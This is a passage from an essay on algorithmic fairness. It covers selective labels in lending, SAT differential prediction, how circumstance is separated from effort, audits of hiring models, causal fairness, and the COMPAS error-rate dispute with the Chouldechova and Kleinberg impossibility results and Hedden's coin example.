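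In the second group of 100, the rule selects 32 people, of whom 16 succeed, and rejects 68. The true positive rate is 100% if none of the 68 would have succeeded and 19% if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies this cautious approach to a related question, considering every pattern of missing labels that the data allow. The resulting ranges can be too wide to support any conclusion.

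Lenders usually estimate the missing outcomes instead, a practice known in the industry as "reject inference" (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). The measured rate then depends on the estimates. If the lender guesses that 12 of the 68 rejected applicants would have repaid, its true positive rate appears to be 16 out of 28, or 57%. If it guesses that only one would have, the rate appears to be 94%. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a system trained to reduce the apparent gap between groups may do so through errors in these estimates, without treating anyone more fairly.

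Correcting for past prejudice can also leave some of it in place. Suppose earlier lenders approved nearly all the good borrowers in one group but only the strongest in another. A threshold that approves 80% of the second group's successful past borrowers will then approve a smaller share of all its good applicants. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, simulated 100,000 loan applicants and imposed true positive parity using only those whom earlier lenders had approved. The resulting thresholds for the disadvantaged group were always higher than true positive parity among all applicants would require.

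Kallus and Zhou's remedy is to give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. For this, the lender needs the features of every applicant, which the Massachusetts settlement requires Earnest to record. But the method cannot help with kinds of applicant whom nobody has approved. To learn about them, a lender would have to approve some applicants it expects to default. Valdrighi and colleagues built a system that explores in this way. It was nearly as fair as one with access to all the true labels, but they tested it only in partly simulated settings.

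### Whether admissions tests underestimate disadvantaged students

Whether formal-plus equal opportunity justifies bonus points depends on which groups a test underestimates. Khan and colleagues argue that the SAT underestimates less privileged students, who have less chance to prepare for it, and as evidence they show that average mathematics scores differ by race. That gap does not establish the claim, because it could also appear on a test that predicts college performance equally well for everyone. Testing the claim requires comparing students with the same score from different groups to see who does better at college.

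Researchers call differences of this kind *differential prediction*. They fit one equation to all students and check whether a group's actual grades are above the predicted ones (under-prediction) or below them (over-prediction). *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019), a College Board study, did this for more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges. SAT scores and high school grades over-predicted the first-year grades of underrepresented minority students, men, and students whose parents had less education, and slightly under-predicted women's grades. Earlier studies mostly found the same patterns for race and sex. They also found that over-prediction for Black and Hispanic students was often larger with high school grades alone, so a college that drops the test may make larger errors.

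Results are similar at highly selective colleges. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) studied students who entered several of these colleges between 2017 and 2023. They compared students who had the same test scores but differed in high school, family income, parents' education or race. The scores did not under-predict how well less advantaged students did in college. Students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups did slightly worse than others with the same scores.

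These studies have a selective labels problem of their own, since colleges have grades only for students who enrolled. Someone admitted with a low score probably had other strengths. Friedman and colleagues note that this does not affect their comparison if those strengths are related to scores in the same way in every group. That may not hold, because *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) finds that elite colleges interpret scores in the context of applicants' backgrounds. To be admitted, a low-scoring student from a rich family may have needed a stronger record in other respects than one from a poor family, which would make the poorer student's grades look worse by comparison.

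First-year grades are also an imperfect label. Students choose courses of different difficulty, so equal averages can reflect unequal achievement. *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity*, which covers 363,004 students at 107 institutions, reports that admissions measures predicted performance appreciably better once the researchers accounted for course choice. Marini and colleagues mention that some groups may also find it harder to adjust to college. If colleges treat some students worse, those students' grades will understate what they could have achieved elsewhere.

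Results also differ between colleges. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce examined 176 colleges in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*. According to Higher Ed Dive, predictions from the mathematics section were inaccurate by gender at 16% of the colleges, and predictions from the reading section were inaccurate for Black and White students at 20%. A single national correction would therefore be wrong at many colleges.

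The evidence is strong enough to reject the general claim that the SAT under-predicts disadvantaged students' grades. On these figures, formal-plus equal opportunity would more readily justify a few extra points for women than for poor or minority applicants. This does not undermine the third view, which supports adjusting for missed schooling even if the test predicted grades perfectly.

### Fitness and desert

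The SAT debate often conflates two meanings of "merit". One is *fitness*, how well a person would serve the institution's legitimate goals. The other is *desert*, what a person is owed for what she has done. A label can accurately measure fitness without providing any information about desert.

Suppose two applicants would both earn a 3.5 grade average at college, but one had private tutors and the other studied at night after work. They are equally fit for the place, but many people would say the second deserves it more. Another student may have worked as hard as anyone could and still not be ready for a physics degree. Better data on college grades would not resolve either case, because people can agree on what grades the students would get and still disagree about who merits a place.

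Fitness and desert matter to different doctrines. Formal equal opportunity depends only on fitness, so a valid record of job performance or loan repayment may be enough. Luck egalitarians need to know which results people are responsible for. Heidari and colleagues interpret equalised odds by assuming that people with the same label are equally deserving, a moral claim that no test of prediction can support. Rawls's principle depends on talent and willingness rather than desert, but the label also reflects everything else that affects success.

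Even fitness depends on what the institution is trying to achieve. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that applicants may have their own ideas about who counts as similar, and may think a job should go to those who would benefit most from it or need it most. In the health-care case, researchers could show that cost was the wrong label because the programme's stated purpose was to help patients with complex needs. A college that wants good grades, future leaders and a mixed class has no single purpose to check a label against. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that quantitative parity conditions might capture "at most one or two" of the four conceptions of equal opportunity that Arneson describes.

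### Auditing hiring models without a label

Auditors of hiring software often have no label for merit. They can submit applications to a language model that screens résumés, but they cannot find out how the rejected applicants would have performed in the job. They can still swap the names on the applications or compare selection rates.

In a name-swap audit, the auditor submits the same résumé under names that suggest different races or sexes. Suppose a model recommends 500 of 1,000 résumés for interview under one set of names and 450 under another. The résumés are otherwise identical, so if the gap is too large to be chance, the names caused it. The audit directly tests one requirement of formal equal opportunity, that selectors ignore irrelevant traits, and it needs no measure of merit.

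Passing the audit proves much less, because a model that ranked applicants by the length of their résumés would treat every name alike and still fail to select on qualifications. Résumés also contain other clues to group membership, such as attendance at a women's college, that stay the same when the name changes. Because the audit also leaves the applicant's schooling and work experience unchanged, it is much narrower than counterfactual fairness and cannot test fair equality of opportunity or luck egalitarianism.

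Comparing selection rates tests demographic parity, but it cannot by itself separate bias from a difference in qualifications. It can also mislead when groups are small. If a model gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, there is still about a 13% chance that fewer than eight in a group of 20 will be selected, which would put the group's rate below 80% of the rate expected for everyone else. In a group of 200, the chance of falling below that threshold is about 0.2%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* therefore recommends statistical tests that account for group size instead of a fixed cut-off.

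The same thesis proposes a method for auditing rankings whose inner workings are secret. The auditor first removes the part of the ranking that job-related features can explain, then checks whether the rest depends on race or sex. This comes closer to formal equal opportunity than comparing raw selection rates, because it compares people with similar qualifications. But the auditor must decide which features are job-related. If she includes a biased manager's past ratings, the method will treat the effects of that bias as legitimate.

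To check that a model selects on real qualifications, an employer would have to record valid ratings of how its hires perform. It would also have to hire some applicants whom the model would reject.

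## Whether circumstance can be separated from responsibility

Even perfect records of repayment or job performance would not show how much of a person's success she should be held responsible for. Luck egalitarianism requires distinguishing what people are responsible for from what merely happened to them. Rawls's principle requires a similar distinction between social origin and a person's talent and willingness.

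### Control, choice and identification

Economists who follow John Roemer usually hold people responsible only for what they can control, as Brunori, Hufe and Mahler (2023) do in *The roots of inequality*. G. A. Cohen held people responsible for what they choose, so he thought that someone with an expensive taste that she neither chose nor could now lose was simply unlucky. Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing that people are responsible for the preferences they identify with, wherever these came from, but not for cravings they wish they did not have.

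The three ways of drawing the line can lead to different judgements about the same credit file. Suppose Tom misses payments because he forgets them. He could have set up automatic payments, so his control over the situation counts against him, but he never decided not to set them up. Maria grew up among musicians and loves the cello, which keeps her in badly paid work. She did not choose this love and would never give it up, so Dworkin would hold her responsible for her low income and Cohen might not. Lee gambles and hates the urge to do it. Dworkin would treat the craving as a misfortune, while someone who bases responsibility on control would ask whether Lee could have got treatment. A lender's records would show the late payments, low income and debt, but not the reasons for them.

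### Leaving the line to politics

Researchers typically list sex, race and family background as circumstances. Roemer would let each society decide through its politics what belongs on the list, which is practical because governments already decide which traits the law protects. But voters can get the list wrong. Richard Arneson imagines a society that teaches girls not to be ambitious. Most people there would probably classify ambition as effort, and a system built on their list would not correct for the resulting disadvantage.

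Software can't resolve the disagreement either. Liu and colleagues require RAWLSNET's users to say which variables justify unequal outcomes before it calculates any admission rates.

A model built this way operationalises one party's version of the doctrine, but it is still useful because people who reject its list of circumstances can rerun the calculation with their own. Suppose women at a firm earn 20% less than men on average, but only 8% less than men in the same occupation. Someone who regards occupation as a free choice will count only the 8% as unfair, while someone who thinks upbringing steers women into certain jobs will count the whole 20%. They disagree about the other 12 points, but both can object to the 8%. A finding that holds under every seriously proposed list is much stronger evidence of unequal opportunity than one that depends on a single list.

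People who agree that control separates circumstance from responsibility may still list different circumstances. Nobody controls their age, for example, but Brunori and colleagues leave it out because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so income gaps between age groups tend to even out over a lifetime. Other economists have included age as a circumstance.

### Counting the types

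Once a society has its list of circumstances, researchers must sort people into types, one for each combination of values. Six circumstances with three possible values each make 3⁶ = 729 types, so a survey of 10,000 people has an average of about 14 per type. Ten such circumstances make 59,049 types, nearly three times the number of people in the largest national sample that Brunori and colleagues used (Italy's, with 21,070).

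When types contain few people, sampling error makes the types look unequal even if they aren't. Suppose all 729 types have identical prospects and the standard deviation of income is half the average, which is close to the figure in many European countries. The average of 14 incomes from one type will then typically miss the true average by about 13%. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. Here, the Gini index of the type averages would be about 0.08, although the true figure is zero.

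Using fewer types solves this problem but counts some effects of circumstance as effort. If researchers divide the 10,000 people only by three levels of parental education, each type has more than 3,300 members and its average is reliable. But each type then mixes children raised by one parent with children raised by two, and any effect of that difference counts as effort. Wienand and colleagues define types by parental income alone, though their method allows other circumstances. A brother and sister then belong to the same type, so a gap between their prospects does not count as unequal opportunity.

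At the other extreme, a long enough list of circumstances puts everyone in a type of their own. There is then nobody of the same type to compare them with, so all inequality appears to come from circumstance. More data would not necessarily help, because if genes and upbringing fully determine how people behave, a complete list of circumstances would leave nothing to attribute to effort.

### Why economists read their estimates as lower bounds

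Most studies avoid measuring effort. They predict each person's income, y, from recorded circumstances, c, and measure how unequal the predictions are:

y = E(y | c) + ε

A person's income y can be written as E(y | c) + ε, where E(y | c) is the average income of people with circumstances c and ε is everything else. The ε term includes effort and luck, but also every circumstance the survey did not record, such as the quality of the person's primary school. Recording one of these circumstances would move its effect from ε into E(y | c). With enough data, this can raise the estimate of unequal opportunity but not lower it, so economists usually treat the estimate as a lower bound.

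With too many types for the size of the sample, chance differences push the estimate up, possibly above the true value. The reading also depends on counting effort caused by circumstances as part of those circumstances. If professionals' children earn more partly because they study longer, E(y | c) includes the rewards of that extra study, and someone who thinks they deserve those rewards could regard the estimate as too high.

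### Letting an algorithm choose the types

Brunori and colleagues use *regression trees* to decide which circumstances matter enough to divide people by. The method works as follows:

1. Test whether income is related to each circumstance, using a stricter standard when there are many circumstances to test.
2. If no relationship is significant at the 1% level, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the circumstance with the strongest evidence of a relationship and split the sample in two where the difference is clearest.
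4. Repeat the process within each part.

The groups left at the end are the types. Brunori et al. (2018), an earlier version of the study, explains that each test is in effect a test of equal opportunity within a group. If the algorithm makes no splits, the researchers cannot reject the hypothesis that opportunities are equal. This does not show that they are equal, because the test can miss real differences in a small sample.

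A small change in the sample can change a single tree a great deal, so Brunori and colleagues also use a *forest*, which averages 200 trees. Each tree uses about 60% of the people, and the algorithm considers only a random selection of circumstances at each split. Forests predict better than single trees, but the trees in a forest sort people differently, so there is no single set of types. This makes forests good for estimating inequality across a country but unsuitable for ranking individuals within their type.

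The researchers applied both methods to a 2011 survey of people aged 30 to 60 in 31 European countries, which included questions about their parents and their home at age 14. Forests predicted the incomes of people left out of the calculation better than any other method tested. The errors of a standard regression were about 8% larger on average. The regression also gave a higher estimate of unequal opportunity than the forest in 21 countries. It rated Sweden and the Netherlands as similar to Germany and France, whereas the forest placed Sweden and the Netherlands among the countries with the most equal opportunities.

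Earlier studies using the same survey had ranked countries very differently, and the correlation between two of these rankings was only 0.09. For ten countries, Brunori and colleagues also compared rankings with separate evidence on how closely children's incomes follow their parents'. The correlation was 0.89 for the forest-based ranking and between 0.44 and 0.66 for the rankings from three earlier studies. *Educational Inequality of Opportunity and Mobility in Europe* adds a bias correction and standard errors to forest-based estimates.

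The algorithm is a real advance on the counting problem, but it does not help draw the line between circumstance and responsibility, because it selects only from circumstances that the researchers have already listed. If they listed hours of study, the algorithm would split people by it.

### Whether equal rank means equal responsibility

Roemer's ranking within types assumes that nobody is responsible for how hard their type works on average. The British political philosopher Brian Barry objected that hard work deserves its reward whatever its origin. On his view, a child who studies 20 hours a week because their parents insist on it has still made more effort than one who studies 10, even if each ranks in the middle of their own type.

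Ranks also don't reflect the size of the differences between people. Suppose hours of study are spread evenly between 10 and 11 a week in one type, and between 2 and 20 in another. Roemer's method gives a child the same credit for rising from the middle to the top tenth of either type, although this takes about 24 more minutes a week in the first and more than seven more hours in the second.

A person's rank can also change when researchers change the list of circumstances. A girl whose parents are manual workers and own their home might study more than 80% of manual workers' children do, but more than only 60% of those whose parents also own their home. Adding home ownership to the list would then lower her measured effort, although she has done nothing differently. Any circumstance left off the list also affects ranks directly. If private tutoring is left off, a child with a tutor will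 seem to have tried harder than others of the same type.

A defender can reply that Roemer designed the method for public policy. A government deciding how to divide school funding between districts needs a reasonable comparison of large groups and can tolerate mistakes about individuals. Ranks are better for this than raw hours of study, which don't account for circumstances. But a college that admits applicants by their rank within their type is judging individuals, and the girl whose parents own their home could lose her place because of how someone drew the types.

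### Whether race and sex are causes

Counterfactual fairness and its path-specific versions depend on a causal model. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) explains that researchers who trace effects along different paths often assume they know the complete causal graph, or diagram of causes and effects. Deciding which paths are acceptable also requires them to decide again what counts as circumstance and what counts as responsibility.

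Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Their main case is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44% of men and 35% of women were admitted overall, but the gap disappeared within departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl drew a causal diagram of the case with one arrow from sex to choice of department and another directly from sex to admission. Calculating the direct effect means imagining that an applicant's sex changes while her department stays the same. This requires *modularity*, the assumption that one could alter each causal mechanism without altering the others.

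Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for social categories. They compare sex to Catholicism. Belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is, so researchers could not treat it as an effect to be switched off while leaving the religion otherwise the same. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in our society. If sex were only a bodily trait, like attached earlobes, rejecting women would be an odd personal prejudice without the special wrong of sex discrimination.

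If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, nobody can neatly classify sex as a circumstance and choice of department as the applicant's responsibility. But applicants may still be responsible for what they choose. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can reject a doctrine that helps define the religion. Likewise, a woman may freely choose mathematics in a society that associates it with men, and how far she is responsible for that choice depends on how free she was.

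*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes three of several replies meant to keep race and sex as causes. In the first, the cause is other people's *perception* of race. In the second, race is a bundle of features that researchers can change one at a time. In the third, the causes are signals of race, such as names. These replies suit experiments on employers, such as a well-known study in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more calls for interview than those with Black-sounding names. But counterfactual fairness concerns how a person's whole life would have gone if she had belonged to another group, and an employer's perception of her name is a small part of that.

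Mossé and colleagues think none of the three solves the modularity problem, and they propose using two models. They imagine a bird trained to peck at red things. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so "red" and "crimson" cannot be separate causes in one model. But a model of broad colours and a separate model of exact shades can both correctly explain why the bird pecks. Race could similarly appear in a high-level model, while the names, schooling and other features that make it up appear in a lower-level one. Changing a person's race in the high-level model then means changing some of these features in the lower-level one.

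This works only if different ways of making the same high-level change have nearly the same effect. The bird pecks at every shade of red, but an employer might care much more about an applicant's university than about her name, so changing one would give a different "effect of race" from changing the other. Mossé and colleagues accept that people must still make moral judgements about which features make up race and which comparisons matter. They answer the claim that causal models of race are impossible, but the choice of features is as open to dispute as Roemer's list of circumstances.

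This argument applies less to the economists' estimates. They measure how well circumstances predict income, which requires no claim about what would happen if someone's race or sex were different.

### Measuring effort from change over time

Two people can have identical CVs although one had to work much harder for hers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, try to measure this difference directly. Earlier metrics usually measured how much an applicant would have to change to get a favourable decision. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this amount depends on the model making the decision, and that the measure makes no sense for people the model has already approved. They instead measure how much progress a person has already made.

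They borrow a philosophical account of effort as a force that works against resistance, and model it on Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. For income, their formula is:

effort = m × σ(a)

Here m, the "inertia", represents disadvantages outside a person's control. The trend, a, is based on yearly changes in income, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers then apply familiar fairness conditions to people with similar effort scores. One requires these people to have the same chance of each prediction whatever their race, sex or age.

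An experiment with 149 university-educated Americans tested whether the trend matters to ordinary people. Participants saw four years of income or arrest figures for pairs of real households or defendants. They rated how much each pair differed in trend, in total and overall, and gave each household or defendant a "fair" risk score.

| Correlation with | Arrests: trend | Arrests: total | Income: trend | Income: total |
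|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difference between the two | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Difference in "fair" risk scores | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The trend mattered more than the total in every comparison. This does not show that participants were rewarding effort, because a household with rising income may also be more likely to pay its debts. The experiment also did not test m, the part of the formula representing disadvantage.

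Nguyen and colleagues audited models that predicted missed credit card payments for 704 households in a Federal Reserve survey from 2019 to 2022. Three models scored 0.80, 0.88 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 means that similar people with similar effort always get similar predictions. The highest-scoring model was still among the least equal between men and women at higher levels of effort. An ordinary comparison of the sexes had not revealed this inequality.

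The survey did not record childhood poverty, so the researchers used race as a stand-in, which they call imperfect. They set m from national child poverty rates, which were 39% for Black children and 13% for White children. After scaling, m is 1 for every Black household and 0.33 for every White one. With four years of data, a works out as half the change in income between the second and fourth years, in units of $10,000. The formula then gives these scores:

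| Household | Income rises by $20,000 | No change | Income falls by $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| White | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

A Black household whose income fell by $20,000 gets a higher effort score than a White household whose income rose by the same amount. No White household can score above 0.33, however poor its members were as children. A Black household can match a White household's score only if its income fell by about $14,000 or more, so comparing races at "equal effort" means comparing households in very different situations.

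Records of each person's childhood would remove the worst of this problem. Income would still be a doubtful measure of effort, since it also changes when people marry, fall ill or lose their jobs. Some participants in the experiment worried about this. If a person who grew up poor got a $10,000 pay rise, someone would also have to decide how large a rise would show the same effort by a person who grew up comfortably.

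## Whether unequal error rates are unfair, and why the criteria conflict

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure merit and what people are responsible for, a court or lender would still have to choose between fairness criteria, because some of them can rarely be met at the same time. The dispute about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, made this conflict widely known.

### The COMPAS dispute

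COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire about matters such as past arrests, employment, housing and the criminal behaviour of friends and relatives. None of the questions are about race. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk".

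| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The positive label here is a new arrest, so a false positive harms the defendant.

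ProPublica concluded from the unequal error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, since a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) confirmed all these findings with ProPublica's data. She also found that large gaps in error rates remained at a cut-off of 7, after some critics had said that ProPublica's cut-off was too low.

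*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the last row of the table, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica and Northpointe therefore disagreed mainly about which rates should match.

### Why the rates cannot all match

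Chouldechova showed that a tool like COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of the people selected who have the positive label. Correct selections make up p × TPR of the group. For every correct selection there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, so mistaken selections make up p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group with the negative label, gives the false positive rate:

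FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, they would differ between the two earlier groups of 100 applicants, of whom 50 and 20 would succeed, if PPV and TPR were both 80% in each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 50 | 20 |
| Selected, and would succeed (80% of the row above) | 40 | 16 |
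| Selected, but would not succeed (a fifth of all those selected) | 10 | 4 |
| Would not succeed | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

True positive parity and predictive parity both hold in this example, so the conflict arises only when false positive rates must match too.

The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. Across all defendants, PPV was 61% and TPR was 63%. If COMPAS had achieved these rates for both races, its false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with the actual 21.

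Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: that a score is calibrated within groups, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have the positive label; that people with the positive label have the same average score in every group; and that people with the negative label do too. Call these two averages x and y. In a calibrated score, each group's average score equals its base rate, so:

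px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0. Everyone with the positive label then has a score of 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even satisfying all three approximately requires the data to come close to one of these two cases.

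Yes-or-no decisions allow one more exception. A lender that never approves anyone who would default has a false positive rate of zero in every group. If it approved 25 of the 50 good applicants in the first group, 10 of the 20 in the second and nobody else, it would satisfy predictive parity and equalised odds despite the different base rates. Few lenders can be certain that everyone they approve will repay. The same limits apply when judges or loan officers make the predictions.

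### Three moral readings

Heidari and colleagues argue that equalised odds and predictive parity conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what people deserve. They think it is often unnecessary to satisfy both criteria, since a given setting rarely supports both assumptions.

This is sensible advice, but it does not follow from the mathematics. When base rates are equal, a model can satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the two criteria still rest on different assumptions about desert. The criteria also concern different benefits in Heidari and colleagues' own framework. Equalised odds concerns the chance of a favourable decision, and predictive parity concerns the chance of a good outcome afterwards. A person could consistently have a claim to fair treatment in both respects.

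Khan and colleagues associate predictive parity with rewarding past performance and equal error rates with estimating future performance. They argue that no contest can do both when people have had unequal chances in life, and they treat unequal base rates as a sign of unequal chances.

The mathematics does not support this reading either. Base rates can differ for any reason, and the formula applies even if the two groups are learner drivers who practised for their test and learners who did not. All the rates in it compare a prediction with the same later outcome, so none of them measures past performance. If anything, a calibrated score is closer to a correct prediction than a score with equal error rates. Khan and colleagues are right, though, that unequal base rates often result from injustice, and that reducing the injustice would reduce the conflict.

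According to *Relative notions of fairness*, the impossibility results "simply reveal moral dilemmas". A lender that predicts accurately from applicants' present circumstances will usually spread the burden of its mistakes unequally across groups, and people may reasonably care about both accuracy and how that burden is shared. This reading stays closest to the mathematics, but it depends on the premise that both criteria matter morally. If fairness does not require equal error rates, a lender that cannot achieve them faces no dilemma. Ben Green and Lily Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, object that calling a statistical incompatibility an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

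### Hedden's coins

There is a dilemma only if unequal error rates wrong someone. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that in themselves they do not, and his *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) defends this with an imaginary case. Each person receives a coin at random and then enters room A or room B, also at random. Each coin is weighted and labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the person's score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5.

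Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| People whose coins land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share who get heads, among those predicted to | 75% | 60% |
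| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Hedden imagines an algorithm that predicts coin flips for people in two rooms, using only the known bias of each person's coin. He argues that the algorithm is fair, yet it violates ten of the eleven criteria he considers, including demographic parity, true positive parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups. The impossibility results don't explain these violations, because they apply only when base rates differ between groups, and in this example half the people in each room get heads.

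Hedden argues that the method is nevertheless perfectly fair, because it uses the one relevant fact about each person, ignores which room they are in, and predicts as well as any method could be expected to. If a perfectly fair method can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. One such case is enough to show this, even if it is unrealistic. The violation also cannot count as a small unfairness that other considerations outweigh, because a perfectly fair method contains no unfairness at all.

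Hedden argues that we could attach payoffs to the coin predictions without treating anyone worse because of their room. This answers the objection that the predictions seem fair only because nothing depends on them. Suppose everyone predicted to get heads wins £100. Among people whose coins land heads, 90% in room A win, but only 60% in room B. Yet anyone in room B who misses out would also have missed out in room A with the same coin. If the chance of heads is the relevant qualification, formal equal opportunity holds. Luck egalitarians could object that nobody chose their coin, but this objection is equally strong in both rooms.

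Hedden qualifies his conclusion. He accepts that race, unlike the rooms in his example, has been a basis of oppression and affects the facts that models use to make predictions. He allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. He also separates a fair prediction from a fair decision, and thinks the best response to an unjust result may be to change how a court uses the scores, or to change society.

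### Error rates and the mix of risks

The error rates differ between the rooms because most people in room A are clear cases and everyone in room B is a borderline case. Error rates depend on people far from the cut-off as well as on how the rule treats people near it, a problem researchers call *infra-marginality*.

Lending has the same problem. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a hypothetical case in which most defaults follow unexpected job losses and one group of applicants holds less secure jobs. If nobody can foresee which workers will lose their jobs, the lender will make more mistakes about that group, and better data or models will not make the error rates equal.

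A calculation with ProPublica's figures shows how misleading the false positive rate can be. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest. Suppose the police had also arrested about 1,640 other Black people for trivial offences, and that all of them had received low scores and not been arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 23%, the same as for White defendants. None of the 805 would have been better off, and the police would have treated Black residents worse.

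Some researchers therefore prefer to compare people at the margin. They ask, for example, whether the least risky Black defendant whom a court detains is as risky as the least risky White defendant it detains. This avoids the problem that the groups have different mixes of risk, but someone must first decide which facts about a defendant should count towards risk.

### What a gap can still show

Hedden's argument is compatible with the weaker claim that unequal error rates matter in some real settings. Chouldechova shows how they can lead to unequal punishment. If a higher-risk rating lengthens everyone's penalty by the same amount, the gap between two groups' average penalties equals that amount multiplied by the gap in how often they receive the rating. If the rating added ten months of detention, then on ProPublica's figures, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would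 spend about two months longer in jail on average than White defendants.

*Relative notions of fairness* defends comparing error rates on the basis of such burdens. Mistakenly denying someone freedom or a loan is usually worse than being too lenient, and the harm can spread to families and neighbourhoods. A high rate of harmful mistakes may therefore indicate that a system is perpetuating a group's disadvantage. The paper also supports Cole's argument that institutions should bear the burden of improving their predictions.

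This argument justifies investigating a gap, but it does not show that error rates are the right measure of burden. A family loses a parent's wages during detention whether or not the parent would have reoffended, so counting everyone detained makes more sense if the concern is the burden on communities. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants as higher risk, and comparing those shares tests demographic parity rather than equal error rates.

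Deborah Hellman compares the ratio of false positive to false negative rates across groups. A court has to decide how much worse it is to jail someone harmless than to release someone dangerous, and fairness requires it to weigh these errors the same way for every group. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and half the false negative rate for White defendants. This might suggest that the courts were less concerned about wrongly jailing Black people than White people.

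Hellman treats such a difference only as a sign of possible unfairness because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the ratio also depends on base rates. The coin example shows that the ratio can differ even when base rates are equal. It is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the rule uses the same cut-off for everyone. The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King also treat unequal ratios as initial evidence, but for them it is evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about each group.

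According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Hedden's coin predictions pass this test because nobody could improve them. A lender that has never collected useful data about a minority would fail it. This seems the most promising way to connect accuracy with fairness, because failing the test means the decision-maker should have done something differently.

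However, it would not clearly support ProPublica's complaint. When ProPublica checked how often the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly by risk, it found almost the same accuracy for Black defendants (62.3%) as for White defendants (62.5%). By this measure, COMPAS was mediocre for both groups.

David Grant points out that poor people who would repay a loan often lack the features that lenders associate with repayment, such as an address in a prosperous area, so they find it harder to show that they are reliable. Robert Long thinks that courts and lenders should consider how much their mistakes harm the people affected. If a wrongful detention does more damage to people in a disadvantaged group, a court should require a higher risk before detaining them. Long's proposal would justify different cut-offs for different groups, but there is no reason to expect those cut-offs to equalise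 error rates.

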